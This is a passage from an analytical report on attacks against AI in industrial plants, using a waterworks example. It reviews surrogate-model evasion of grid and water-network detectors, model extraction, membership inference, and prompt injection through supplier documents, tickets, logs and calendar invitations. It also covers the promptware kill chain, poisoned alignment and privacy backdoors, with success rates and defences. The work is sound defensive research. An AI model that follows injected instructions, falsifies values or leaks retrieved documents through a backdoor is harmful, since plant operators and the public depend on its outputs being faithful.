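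There is more detail on power grids. A control centre can't measure the complete state of a grid, so it calculates the voltages from noisy readings of power flows, a step called state estimation. It then uses the estimated state to work out what the meters should have shown. If *z* is the set of readings and *h*(*x̂*) the set implied by the estimated state *x̂*, the difference

*r* = *z* − *h*(*x̂*)

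should be small, and a large *r* points to bad data. An attacker who changes one meter makes the readings inconsistent with one another. To keep *r* small, the false readings have to fit the physics of the whole grid, and the textbook way to achieve this requires its full layout and electrical properties.

In *DeeBBAA*, Bhattacharjee, Saha and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attacker could use recorded data in place of a grid model. Their attacker never queries the state estimator, but has past power measurements and the corresponding state estimates for part of the network. A neural network trained on these pairs approximates the estimator for that part. The estimator is conventional physics-based software, so the attack extracts process knowledge from a victim that uses no AI.

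The simulations used two standard test grids, with 39 and 118 nodes. The training data covered a simulated year at five-minute intervals and was based on Australian demand, while the attack data was based on New York demand. In most settings, false readings prepared on the surrogate passed the two conventional bad-data tests at least 90% of the time. The exceptions were some cases with the largest changes on the smaller grid, where the tests detected up to about 40% of the false readings. The attack also evaded many of the 12 newer detectors, but one that examines patterns of outliers across the network detected large changes when the attacker altered every meter in the chosen area.

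These results depend on the attacker having extensive access. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the attacker could collect the historical data by eavesdropping between the field equipment and SCADA. That link carries the measurements, but the control centre calculates the state estimates after receiving them, so the attacker would seem to need access to the centre's output as well. The attacker would also have to alter live readings later. The surrogate was trained on data from the same simulated grid it was used against, whereas a real grid's configuration changes as operators switch lines in and out of service. *DeeBBAA* reports how often the attack escaped detection, which is a more practical measure than fidelity but does not show how closely the surrogate matches the estimator. Afrin and Ardakanian, also in Kim's survey, trained a surrogate for a similar attack on machine-learning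 estimators in local distribution grids, again without knowledge of the grid's physical model or the target's design.

Anomaly detectors are the third target. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who sits between the PLCs and SCADA, causes a physical fault and falsifies the readings to hide it. The attacker knows only that the plant uses a deep-learning detector of the same general type as the autoencoders described earlier. The attacker records normal traffic, trains an autoencoder on it and uses the autoencoder to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

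This autoencoder models how the plant behaves. Strictly speaking, it is not a surrogate of the detector, as Erba and colleagues acknowledge. But the detector has learned the same behaviour from the same kind of data, so a good model of the plant helps considerably in predicting what the detector will accept.

Tests of the idea used BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 signals, and WADI, a physical water-distribution testbed in Singapore with 82 signals. The table gives the detector's recall (the share of attack records it flagged) when the attacker could falsify every signal.

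| How the attacker hides the fault | Knowledge of the detector | Recall, BATADAL | Recall, WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replays old normal readings | None | 0 | 0.07 |
| Searches for readings the detector accepts | Complete | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Uses a learned model of the plant | General type only | 0.14 | 0.31 |

Simple replay worked best when the attacker controlled every sensor, so such an attacker does not need a model. A learned model is useful when the attacker controls only some of the sensors. On BATADAL, replaying fewer than 40 of the 43 signals made the detector raise more alarms than no concealment did, because the old readings contradicted the live ones. With the learned model, an attacker who could see and change only the signals of a single PLC still reduced the detector's recall to 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI.

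The method needed little data. With 5% of the normal WADI records, about 16 hours, recall fell to 0.24. That is lower than the 0.31 with the full dataset, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs and that small differences mean little. On BATADAL, the same cut in data made concealment somewhat worse, with recall at 0.22 instead of 0.14. The method also worked against two detectors with different architectures.

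The recall figures count individual records rather than whole attacks, so a detector with a recall of 0.31 could still raise an alarm at some point during a fault that lasts for hours. In a live trial on WADI, however, the detector caught four of five manipulations when they were not concealed and none when they were. Those manipulations lasted between 1 and 22 minutes, and the researchers simulated the falsified readings and gave the attacker control of every signal.

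### What else leaks

In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models often fit their training records slightly better than new ones. For example, an autoencoder might reconstruct a reading from its training data with an unusually small error, and the attacker can use that difference to identify the record. Researchers report the share of records the attacker guesses correctly. If half of the tested records come from the training data, random guessing scores 0.5, so 0.55 would be a weak result.

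In one study cited by Kim and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues carried out membership inference on industrial process-monitoring models that owners share through a query interface, with no knowledge of the models' internals. In another, Luqman and colleagues found that federated learning remains vulnerable even with anonymisation, because neural networks tend to memorise training data. For a hospital, the presence of a patient's record in the training data can itself be sensitive. An attacker has a less obvious reason to care about one chlorine reading. They might learn that the plant once ran in an unusual way, or that its detector's training data included a certain kind of fault as normal operation. This is a modest gain compared with a working copy of the model.

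The data itself is probably more valuable to attackers. A model that predicts generator failures needs a history of sensor readings and maintenance records, which someone has to bring together. CISA warns that attackers can use such centralised data to achieve a more targeted engineering effect. In the waterworks, a single flow reading is useless within minutes, but a year of readings from every pump shows which pumps the town depends on, when demand peaks and how quickly the reservoirs empty.

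CISA treats engineering documents as a separate concern. Network diagrams, control logic, equipment lists and safety information change slowly, so a stolen copy stays useful for years. Measurements normally lose their value sooner, but a trained model can preserve them in statistical form, so deleting the original readings may not remove all the information an attacker could use.

### Can outsiders query a plant's model?

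One objection to query-based extraction is that waterworks almost never offer the public a query interface. Even an intruder on the plant network would have to send queries as false sensor readings, which the detector is designed to notice. Erba and colleagues rule out queries for this reason, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues call it "almost impossible" to query a live grid algorithm without raising suspicion.

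The time required also makes extraction harder. Suppose SCADA accepts one reading every five seconds and an extraction takes 1,500 queries, roughly what Tramèr and colleagues needed for one of the Amazon models. The attacker would have to falsify readings for about two hours. If the detector returned only "alarm" or "no alarm" and this raised the number of queries a hundredfold, the extraction would take nearly nine days. A neural network with dozens of inputs could well take longer.

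This is a strong argument against extraction by queries from inside the plant, but the process knowledge is still exposed. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) described an attacker with partial knowledge who trains a surrogate on relevant data and then transfers the attack to the real detector. Recorded traffic can contain the same kind of information as queries. In *DeeBBAA*, for example, the pairs of measurements and estimates are inputs and outputs of the target. However, these inputs come from the grid's operation and not from the attacker, so the records cover normal operation thoroughly but contain little about unusual states. A surrogate trained on them is therefore weakest in unusual states, where high fidelity matters most.

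Attackers may also be able to go through a vendor. If a vendor hosts the plant's model in its cloud, the model has a query interface, and a stolen account might let an attacker query it without touching a sensor. The vendor may also hold a copy of the training data. CISA advises operators to find out where their data is stored and how AI vendors use it, and to ask whether a product can run on site without a constant connection to the vendor. It also recommends pushing data out of the OT network, so that an outside AI system can work on it without lasting access to the plant. This protects the controllers, but the exported data still needs protection.

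Each substitute for queries has drawbacks for the attacker. Recording traffic requires access to the plant's network or a link to it, and someone with that access may have simpler options. Stolen archives may be old, and drift makes old data less representative of the present plant. Neither source necessarily includes the alarm threshold or the length of the detector's time window. The attacker in Erba's study managed without both, although on WADI the attacker with full knowledge did much better.

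### Limiting queries and answers

If a model has a query interface, the owner can make its answers less precise. If the maintenance model from the earlier example returned only "likely to fail" or "unlikely to fail", with the threshold at 50%, two queries would no longer reveal *w* and *b*. But the attacker could still find the vibration level at which the answer changes by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range. Ten queries would locate it to within about 0.001. They would not show how steeply the risk rises, but an attacker who only wants to stay on the side of the threshold they want doesn't need to know that.

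The search takes many more queries when the model has more inputs. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries when the targets returned only labels, yet their copies still matched the targets on more than 99% of the input space for several types of model. Coarse answers therefore delay extraction, but the delay helps only if someone is monitoring for the extra queries.

They also deprive operators of information. A bare alarm doesn't show whether a reading barely crossed the threshold or went far beyond it, and CISA recommends that operators ask for outputs they can understand and check. A plant could keep detailed scores on the control-room screens and send only labels to outside users, but then a vendor that needs the scores to diagnose a fault would have to get them some other way. Adding noise to the answers has a similar drawback, because near the threshold even a little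 noise can hide a real alarm or create a false one.

Query limits are hard to set in a plant because legitimate use is so heavy. A detector that checks one reading every five seconds handles 17,280 queries a day, more than four times the number needed for the largest of the four extractions from Amazon and BigML. A single cap for all users would either stop the detector or allow extractions of that size, so the owner has to set limits for each account or connection. Even then, a patient attacker can spread the queries over weeks or several stolen accounts. Monitoring the content of queries may work better in a plant than elsewhere, since real readings are consistent with the physics of the process and randomly chosen ones usually aren't. It would be less effective against an attacker who already has some of the plant's data and can make the queries look like normal operation.

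## Prompt injection through documents, logs and telemetry

Poisoning and extraction usually require access to a plant's data, models or network. Prompt injection can require much less access, because outsiders send text to a plant every day. Suppliers send safety sheets, contractors describe repairs, and anyone who tries to log in to a public server leaves a username in its logs. A language model that reads this text may follow instructions hidden in it.

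### Why models confuse instructions with data

An assistant's software gives the language model a single sequence of text. It usually joins the developer's standing instructions *p* (the system prompt), the user's question *q* and any retrieved documents *d*, so that

answer = LLM(*p* ‖ *q* ‖ *d*),

where ‖ means that one text follows the other. The model computes its answer from the whole sequence. Labels can mark where a document starts and ends, but nothing in the model stops the words between the labels from influencing the answer the way the developer's words do.

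*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "prompt injection" to September 2022, when Simon Willison coined it by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a program expects ordinary data. Both attacks cause a system to treat data as instructions. A program can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command, but language models have no equivalent defence. Their behaviour also varies, so an injection that fails once may work the next time.

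Developers train models to prioritize the system prompt over anything in a document, which makes injection less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. A model also can't ignore every instruction in a document. A pump manual is mostly instructions, and an operator who asks how to replace a seal wants the assistant to repeat the relevant ones. The model has to distinguish instructions for the operator from instructions for itself, and an attacker can write text that makes the two hard to tell apart.

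### How outside text gets in

The waterworks might use language models with four kinds of text that outsiders can influence:

| Route | Who can write the text | What the assistant does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier documents | Suppliers, or anyone who can alter a file on its way | Lists the hazards of a new chemical from its safety data sheet |
| Maintenance tickets | Staff, contractors, or anyone with a stolen account | Turns technicians' notes into work orders |
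| Log fields | Anyone who can send a request to a server that keeps logs | Summarises suspicious activity on the customer website |
| Alarm text | Mainly the engineers who set up the alarms, though some IT alerts quote outside text | Explains an alarm and suggests a response |

Log fields are the easiest way for an outsider to inject a prompt, because a good log records exactly what an intruder typed. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an AI system for investigating intrusions, therefore treats logs as partly written by the attacker. The system relies on decoys, which are fake resources that attract intruders. These increase the risk of prompt injection, because an intruder who can write to a decoy can expect a defender to read the result.

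Prompt injection through tickets has already worked outside industrial settings. Brodt and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which a ticket in Jira, a work-tracking system, caused the programming assistant Cursor to leak credentials.

The plant's own measurements offer much less opportunity for prompt injection, because a chlorine reading of 0.6 can't contain an instruction. A false number may still mislead a language model, but that is evasion, not prompt injection. Plant alarms usually combine a fixed message with a number, so an outsider would have to change the alarm configuration to insert text. An alert about the customer website is more exposed because it may quote the request that triggered it.

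### Assistants that advise

*Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2024) provided early evidence that an outsider could control the answers of an assistant that only gives advice. Li, Yang and Sun imagined a utility that uses a language model to pick out news about incidents at renewable energy sites. The attacker can add text to a message but can't see the model's answer.

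Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, answered correctly on 89% to 94% of 423 unaltered messages. When the added text demanded the answer "no", all five missed every incident. Their accuracy was still 52.2% only because that share of the messages didn't concern an incident.

Li and colleagues also tested a control-room assistant whose system prompt contained data on utilities' smart meters. The assistant was supposed to give users only summaries. All five models refused a plain request for the data in all 100 tests but disclosed it in all 100 when the researchers reworded the request. This second attack requires someone who can question the assistant directly, most likely an insider. Neither test included any defence beyond the system prompt, and all five models are now old.

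The choice of model made a large difference in a later study of industrial paperwork, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026). Five models produced six kinds of document, including product data records, chemical hazard summaries and maintenance work orders, from invented source material. The injected instructions told the model to ignore its task, leave information out, falsify a value, break the required format or leak something confidential. Across 3,000 trials, 65.1% of the injections succeeded.

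| Model | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 85.5% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet (version 4.6 or 5; the paper gives both) | 10.7% |

The three worst results came from small open models, which are also the easiest to run on a plant's own computers. An operator who follows CISA's advice to ask for products that work on site may therefore gain control over the data but get a model that is easier to manipulate. Larger open models might do better, but Watson and colleagues didn't test any.

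Falsification worked best of the five kinds of instruction in every type of document, with success rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in maintenance. It succeeded in every trial with GPT-4o and in 45% of those with Claude Sonnet, which resisted the other four kinds at least 95% of the time. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks like a normal part of the job. Technical documents contain real corrections, and an assistant that ignored them would be less useful.

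The overall success rate is probably somewhat higher than a dishonest supplier would achieve. Half of the trials placed the instruction at the end of the prompt, where 73.2% succeeded, but a supplier controls only the document, where 57.0% succeeded. The scoring may also have counted some failures as successes, because a program searched each output for signs of the injected text. In one procurement task, Claude Sonnet kept the correct price but mentioned the false one in a warning to the reader. A simple text search could count such a warning as a successful attack.

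Attackers can also use injection to hide what they are doing. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) studied a security assistant that reads logs but can't run commands or change anything. The attacker has no password or inside access and can only send traffic to a public server. For each test, they generated 200 artificial log entries, 120 of them malicious, and added an injection to each malicious entry. They tested only GPT-4o-mini, which is small and no longer new.

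Open commands to disregard the evidence never led the model to classify a malicious entry as harmless. False claims of authority, written to look like a security administrator's note, succeeded 68% of the time when there was no defence. Text that imitated the structure of the log and its analysis succeeded only 17% of the time in classification but distorted 96% of summaries. Those summaries left out the attack, played it down or suggested that nobody needed to act, but none explicitly called the entry harmless, so a check for the word "benign" would not have detected the distortion.

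These rates apply to single entries, but a real intrusion leaves many, and the defender needs to catch only one. If five entries each had a 68% chance of passing as harmless, and the chances were independent, all five would pass about 15% of the time (0.68⁵ ≈ 0.15). A summary of a whole batch could be easier to corrupt, because one injected entry might change how the model describes the others, but Pandey and Bhujang tested the entries one at a time.

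They also built a simulated analyst based on earlier research. It predicted a 92% success rate for open commands in undefended classification, where the real model's rate was zero. A plant that tests its assistant only with well-known injections could therefore get a reassuring result that is little evidence of how the assistant would handle newer attacks.

### Agents that act

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that keeps track of its situation, makes plans and changes its environment through tools or other agents. Chu notes that a combination of actions can cause harm even when the agent has permission for each one. Checking permission for each action separately may therefore not stop a manipulated agent.

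The most detailed test of such a system comes from IT operations rather than an industrial plant. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) studies agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. These agents read telemetry, which here means logs, performance figures and records of how requests move through the system. The attacker knows nothing about the system in advance and can use only its public interface.

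The attack exploits the agent's normal response to alerts. The attacker causes errors that leave misleading text in the telemetry. Enough errors raise an alert that starts the agent, which finds the text while looking for the cause. The text contains a plausible but false explanation and a harmful "repair". In the study, the repairs were installing software from an untrusted source, returning to a version with known security flaws, or weakening a security setting.

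The researchers tested two agent designs, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system, all running in isolation. Over 180 trials, the agents recommended or carried out the attacker's repair about 90% of the time (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1). The rate was lowest on the hotel system, at 82%, because the only outside text there came from web addresses, whose encoding garbled the attacker's message. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the researchers found no errors when they checked 20 of its decisions by hand.

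Ordinary prompt injections failed completely in the configuration that had been easiest to attack. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of those runs and mostly ignored it in the rest. Much like the false corrections in Watson's documents, the successful attack gave the agent a wrong answer to the question it was already working on, rather than ordering it to abandon its task.

An operator might require a person's approval before the agent changes anything. This helps only if the person can recognise a bad proposal, but Pasquini and colleagues found that the agents made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one example, an agent added the exact version of the web server, a true detail that the attacker had not supplied. The trials had no human reviewers, so they don't show how often people would have approved the repairs.

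In the waterworks, an agent of this kind would more likely maintain servers than run pumps. The attack also requires the agent to read logs from a public interface, so the customer website is a more likely entry point than the SCADA server. Even so, a bad repair to a server that holds plant data could give the attacker the access needed for a later step.

### When injected text controls physical devices

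In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used injected text to operate equipment in a home. They attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant by hiding instructions in emails, shared documents and calendar invitations. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the invitation and, in some of the attacks, followed the hidden instructions.

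The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, all on their own accounts. Some opened an apartment's windows and switched on its boiler, while others located the user or streamed video of them. The attacker needed to know only the user's email address, not how the assistant worked internally.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, using their own scores for impact and likelihood. They estimated that defences could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google responded with more confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injected text. Google said it had tested the changes extensively, but its statement gives no success rates.

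The same attack would face more obstacles in a plant. The home assistant already had permission to operate the windows and boiler, and its owner had connected everything to one account. At the waterworks, an assistant on the office network normally has no direct connection to the PLC. An instruction that reached the PLC would still have to get past any limits in the PLC's program, and the safety instrumented system also protects the chlorine gas supply. Operators also watch the process, whereas the apartment may be empty.

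These obstacles depend on how the plant is built, not on the language model. If the operators connect an agent to SCADA and let it change set points, they remove many of the obstacles that keep a malicious invitation from affecting a pump. The attack could also do far more harm than running a boiler in an empty apartment.

### The promptware kill chain

Brodt, Nassi and colleagues argue that "prompt injection" is now too narrow a name for attacks like these. They call the injected text "promptware" because it can behave like malware, and they divide an attack into seven stages. They present the stages as a way to organise analysis, since attackers can skip or combine them. The last column shows how many of the 36 studies and incidents they list include each stage.

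| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's input | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something that its training or instructions forbid | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text uses the model to find out what data and tools are available | 1 |
| Persistence | The text remains in the assistant's memory or in material it retrieves again | 17 |
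| Command and control | The assistant repeatedly fetches new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, moves money, runs code or operates a device | 36 |

The calendar attack covers five of these stages. The invitation provides initial access and stays in the calendar, where the assistant can retrieve it again. The injected text then gets around a restriction on tool use, reaches other applications on the phone and operates the devices.

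The February 2026 version of the paper gives inconsistent totals for cases that cover four or more stages. The abstract gives 21 or more, and the introduction gives 15 or more. The case list contains 22: none from 2023, seven from 2024 and 15 from 2025 and January 2026, so the introduction's figure may refer only to the last period. No case covers more than five stages.

The increase suggests that attacks have become more elaborate, but the researchers chose prominent cases, so it doesn't show how common such attacks are. Four stages is also an easy threshold to reach, because nearly every case includes initial access, privilege escalation and a final action, and needs only one more. None of the cases takes place in an industrial plant, and only the calendar study involves household or other physical equipment.

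Some attacks on a plant may need fewer stages. Brodt and colleagues note that an attacker can skip privilege escalation if the model would carry out the requested action anyway. As the tests on IT systems showed, an agent that regularly changes software versions is unlikely to refuse another change.

### Filters, labels and separation

Filters search incoming text for signs of an injection. Pasquini and colleagues report that their attack consistently evaded three of them: Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and DataSentinel. The filters look for attempts to redirect a model, but the attack text resembled a technical explanation. Brodt and colleagues rate filters as expensive to maintain because they need updates whenever attackers change their methods.

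Pandey and Bhujang tested simpler defences on their security assistant. They labelled the log fields as untrusted data, then added either a program that removed suspicious words or a rule that limited the model to a few fixed answers. The table gives the average success rate across all four kinds of injection and three tasks, then the rate for the most successful kind in each task.

| Defence | Average | Best attack on classification | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on recommended responses |
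|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Labels | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Labels and word removal | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Labels and fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The averages make the defences look better than they are, because two of the four kinds of injection rarely worked even without a defence. An attacker who knew this would use one of the other two. Fixed answers have the lowest average attack success rate, but they do slightly worse than word removal against the best attack in each task, which succeeds 30% of the time on average compared with 26% for word removal. That difference is too small to rank the two defences, since the margin of error for a single rate is 7 to 9 percentage points. The researchers did not test the two defences together.

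A model restricted to fixed answers still reads the injected text, so a note falsely attributed to an administrator may affect whether it answers "benign" or "malicious". In the classification task, false claims of authority succeeded 33% of the time with fixed answers and 15% of the time with labels alone.

Repeated attempts increase the remaining risk when an attacker needs only one success, such as getting an agent to make a single harmful change. If each attempt had an 11.8% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 72%. Identical attempts on the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the attacker would have to vary the text.

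Pandey and Bhujang didn't test an adaptive attacker, so their lowest rates may be too optimistic. Pasquini and colleagues call reliable protection against adaptive attackers an open problem for language models in general.

Their own defence, AIOpsShield, avoids part of the problem by removing outside text instead of trying to recognise an attack. Before the agent is deployed, the defenders send harmless marker text through the public interface and see which telemetry fields it appears in. They then write templates for those fields. Once the agent is running, the software replaces any text an outsider has entered in them with a neutral name such as "User 12", and reuses that name whenever the same text reappears. The telemetry still shows the agent that one user caused 50 errors, but not what the user typed.

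When the researchers repeated their attacks with this defence in place, none succeeded. They also report that it had no practical effect on the agents' ability to diagnose faults. Repeating the same attacks doesn't test the defence against an adaptive attacker, but rewording the injected text wouldn't help if the agent never received it. The attacker would have to find a field the defenders had missed, text that doesn't fit a template, or another source that the agent reads.

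This approach should work for much of a plant's telemetry, which consists of numbers and fixed codes, but not for maintenance notes or safety data sheets, because the assistant needs the outsider's actual words. For example, an assistant can't turn a technician's note into a work order if the software has replaced the note with "Text 12".

For free text, developers can separate the tasks instead. In one design that Brodt and colleagues describe, one model handles the user's request and a second handles untrusted material. They classify this as prevention, but it restricts conversation and requires a substantial redesign.

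In another design, the agent commits to a plan before it reads any outside text. An agent at the waterworks might plan to read a ticket and then create a work order. Text in the ticket couldn't add a third step, such as emailing the plant's data to someone, but it could still put the wrong part number in the order. Attackers have already adapted to this design by planting a conditional instruction that takes effect later, when the user makes an ordinary remark and the agent starts a new plan.

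None of these designs can verify that a supplier's figure is true. Even a model that ignored every instruction in a document could copy a false chlorine concentration into a hazard summary. Watson and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several sources. The waterworks could check the concentration against the purchase specification and its own laboratory test before anyone uses the summary, so an attacker would have to falsify those as well.

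## How one attack prepares the next

An office assistant that follows instructions hidden in a supplier's document may leak a file or give a wrong answer, but it can't change the chlorine dose. To change the dose, an attacker has to use the result of one attack in another. Researchers have tested several such pairs in a single experiment, though mostly on general language and image models. On industrial data they have mainly tested one pair, in which the attacker uses a surrogate model to prepare an evasion attack.

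One reason is that different research communities study the different attacks. Kim and colleagues' survey of 101 studies sorts attacks on industrial AI into poisoning, evasion and extraction. It has no class for prompt injection, and its search terms didn't include it. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers poisoning and prompt injection, but model extraction is outside its main scope. Both choices make sense for the models each survey considers, since a sensor model takes no text that could carry an injected prompt. But a plant may run both sensor models and language models, and neither survey covers the whole of an attack chain that crosses from one to the other.

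### Poisoning that opens a model to injection

Developers usually train a language model further on examples of good and bad answers, a step called alignment, so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful responses. In *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (2024), Shao, Liu and colleagues tested whether poisoned examples at this step make later prompt injections more likely to work. An attacker could publish a poisoned dataset for developers to download, or rate a chatbot's answers dishonestly when its provider collects feedback for training.

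Each poisoned example joined two unrelated tasks in the form of a prompt injection and marked the answer to the second task as the better one. This trained the model to drop the first task when its input took that form. Unlike a backdoor, the attack has no fixed trigger, and the poisoned models also became more vulnerable to forms of injection that weren't in the poisoned examples.

The researchers aligned four open models on 1,000 examples, with and without an extra 10% of poisoned examples. They then injected seven ordinary language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, into prompts for the same seven tasks. The table gives average scores for one of the two alignment datasets. A score of 1 would mean that every injection worked.

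| Model | Injected task completed, clean / poisoned | Injected task completed and original task dropped, clean / poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.42 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.39 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.55 / 0.66 | 0.39 / 0.66 |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 0.38 / 0.56 | 0.22 / 0.54 |
| Falcon (7 billion) | 0.43 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.51 |

The right-hand column overstates the effect. Llama 3's figure in that column rises by 27 points, but the rate at which the model completed the injected task rises by only 11. The other 16 points come from injections that already worked on the clean model, which had also done what the user asked. An attacker might well prefer the clean model's behaviour in those cases, because an operator who asks for a summary and gets something else will probably notice.

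The poisoned models scored within three percentage points of the clean ones on three standard benchmarks, so an ordinary acceptance test would not reveal the problem. The detector BEAT recognised at least 98% of injections in the form used to make the poison, but at most 16% of those in the simplest form. However, poisoning has to imitate injection to have much effect. When Shao and colleagues instead tried a conventional backdoor with a fixed trigger word, Llama 3 became no more vulnerable to prompt injection.

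A plant is unlikely to align a language model itself, so this link between attacks would have to be made at the model's supplier. The attacker would still need a way to get text into the finished assistant's input.

### Poisoning that makes a model leak

Poisoning can also help an attacker read private data. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone who can add a few records to a training set can use them to learn about the other records.

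A toy example shows their simplest case. Suppose a fault classifier at the waterworks finds the three training records most similar to a new reading and takes a majority vote of their labels. The attacker wants to know whether a particular reading, labelled "fault", is in the training data. They add one copy labelled "fault", one copy labelled "normal" and one nearly identical record labelled "normal", and later ask the classifier about that reading. If the original record is in the training data, the three closest records are the original and the two copies, so the classifier answers "fault". If it is missing, the nearly identical record takes its place among the three, and the classifier answers "normal".

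A neural network has no such tie to break, but the same idea works statistically. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack correctly identified a targeted image as a training record 59% of the time with eight poisoned images in a training set of 50,000, compared with 7% without poisoning. In a language model, 64 poisoned sentences cut the median number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230. The attacker poisons the data only once, but must already know which record or type of secret to look for.

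*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that companies often fine-tune on private data that outsiders can't write to. Researchers therefore moved the attack to the pretrained model that a company downloads first. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) showed that an attacker who tampers with this model's weights can later reconstruct individual fine-tuning records. A second paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), used poisoned pretrained models to make membership inference more precise. It recommends that publishers release checksums, short fingerprints of a file that change if anyone alters it. Checksums would expose a tampered copy, but they can't help if the publisher is the attacker.

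More recent work again considers attackers with little access. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied a company that trains a model on conversations contributed by its users. One user contributes poisoned examples, then questions the finished model to recover what other people had asked. The attacker sees only the text the model produces and doesn't know which base model the company started from.

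With 50 poisoned examples, the share of training questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% in one model and from 1.90% to 5.85% in another. Most of the data stays hidden, but the best filter tested for detecting the poisoned examples had an F1 score of only 0.378.

In this experiment, the attacker also used a small public model as a stand-in for the target, first to choose topics for the poison and later to decide which topics to ask more about. The stand-in wasn't a copy of the target, so the attacker didn't have to extract anything beforehand. However, the questioning produced up to about 40,000 answers, a volume a provider could notice.

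The nearest equivalent for a plant would be a vendor that fine-tunes one maintenance assistant on questions from many customers. A dishonest customer could then learn about another plant's faults without entering its network. Furukawa and Oprea tested mainly mathematics and programming questions, with supplementary tests on general-purpose instructions, so it is unclear how well this would work with maintenance logs.

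An attacker who controls training itself can cause a far larger leak. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) reports leakage figures of 99% or higher for a targeted secret on every model tested, with little loss of ordinary performance. In that experiment, the attacker both added data and changed the training procedure.

*RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with the same control who steals the documents an assistant retrieves rather than its training data. The attacker publishes a language model with a backdoor, and the victim connects it to a private document collection. When a question contains the backdoor's trigger, the model returns the retrieved documents in disguised form, and the attacker decodes them. The attack succeeded in 58% to 100% of cases on models with about 3 billion parameters. Three detection methods lowered its success rate by at most 10 percentage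 points, because they mostly look for text that resembles the documents.

Chen and colleagues counted a leak as successful when the recovered text overlapped enough with the original. On a collection of program code, models without a backdoor met that criterion 40% to 44% of the time, presumably because a good answer to a coding question resembles the code it draws on. The results for medical conversations and company emails are more convincing, since these models scored almost zero on them. In a plant, the attacker would also need to query the internal assistant and see its answers, which an outside model supplier normally can't do.

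### Surrogates that prepare evasion

An attacker with a surrogate, their own copy of the plant's model, can test thousands of false readings on it and send the plant only the ones the copy accepts. This method relies on transferability, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines as the tendency of inputs designed to fool one model to fool another. *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025), a paper on intrusion detection, stresses that the target receives no suspicious queries during this preparation, so its owner has nothing to investigate until the attack begins.

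The use of surrogate models to prepare evasion is the only link with substantial industrial evidence. In the tests by Erba and colleagues and in the *DeeBBAA* simulations, false readings prepared with models trained on recorded data often escaped detection. Neither attack queried the target, so these results are much less relevant to query-based extraction.

Transfer can also fail. *CITADEL* (2026) describes a two-stage detector for jamming, radio interference that disrupts wireless traffic, in industrial networks. Its developers trained surrogates on the same kind of data as the detector and used them to prepare disguised interference within physical limits. The success rate against the second stage was 0.0% in all 112 configurations. Some of the interference did get past the whole detector, but the detector missed undisguised jamming of that type at about the same rate, so these misses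 are not evidence that the attack worked.

The developers were testing their own defence, and wireless signals differ from readings in a water plant. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that an attacker with a surrogate can evade the original model. A detector that combines several signals may share fewer exploitable blind spots with a surrogate.

Adversarial training, a defence against evasion, can make the earlier step of extracting the model easier. Developers generate inputs designed to fool the model and then train it to answer them correctly. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, compared query-based extraction of image classifiers trained with and without it. Copies of the protected models were up to 1.2 times as accurate and as faithful to the originals as copies of the unprotected models, and the attacker needed less than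 three quarters as many queries.

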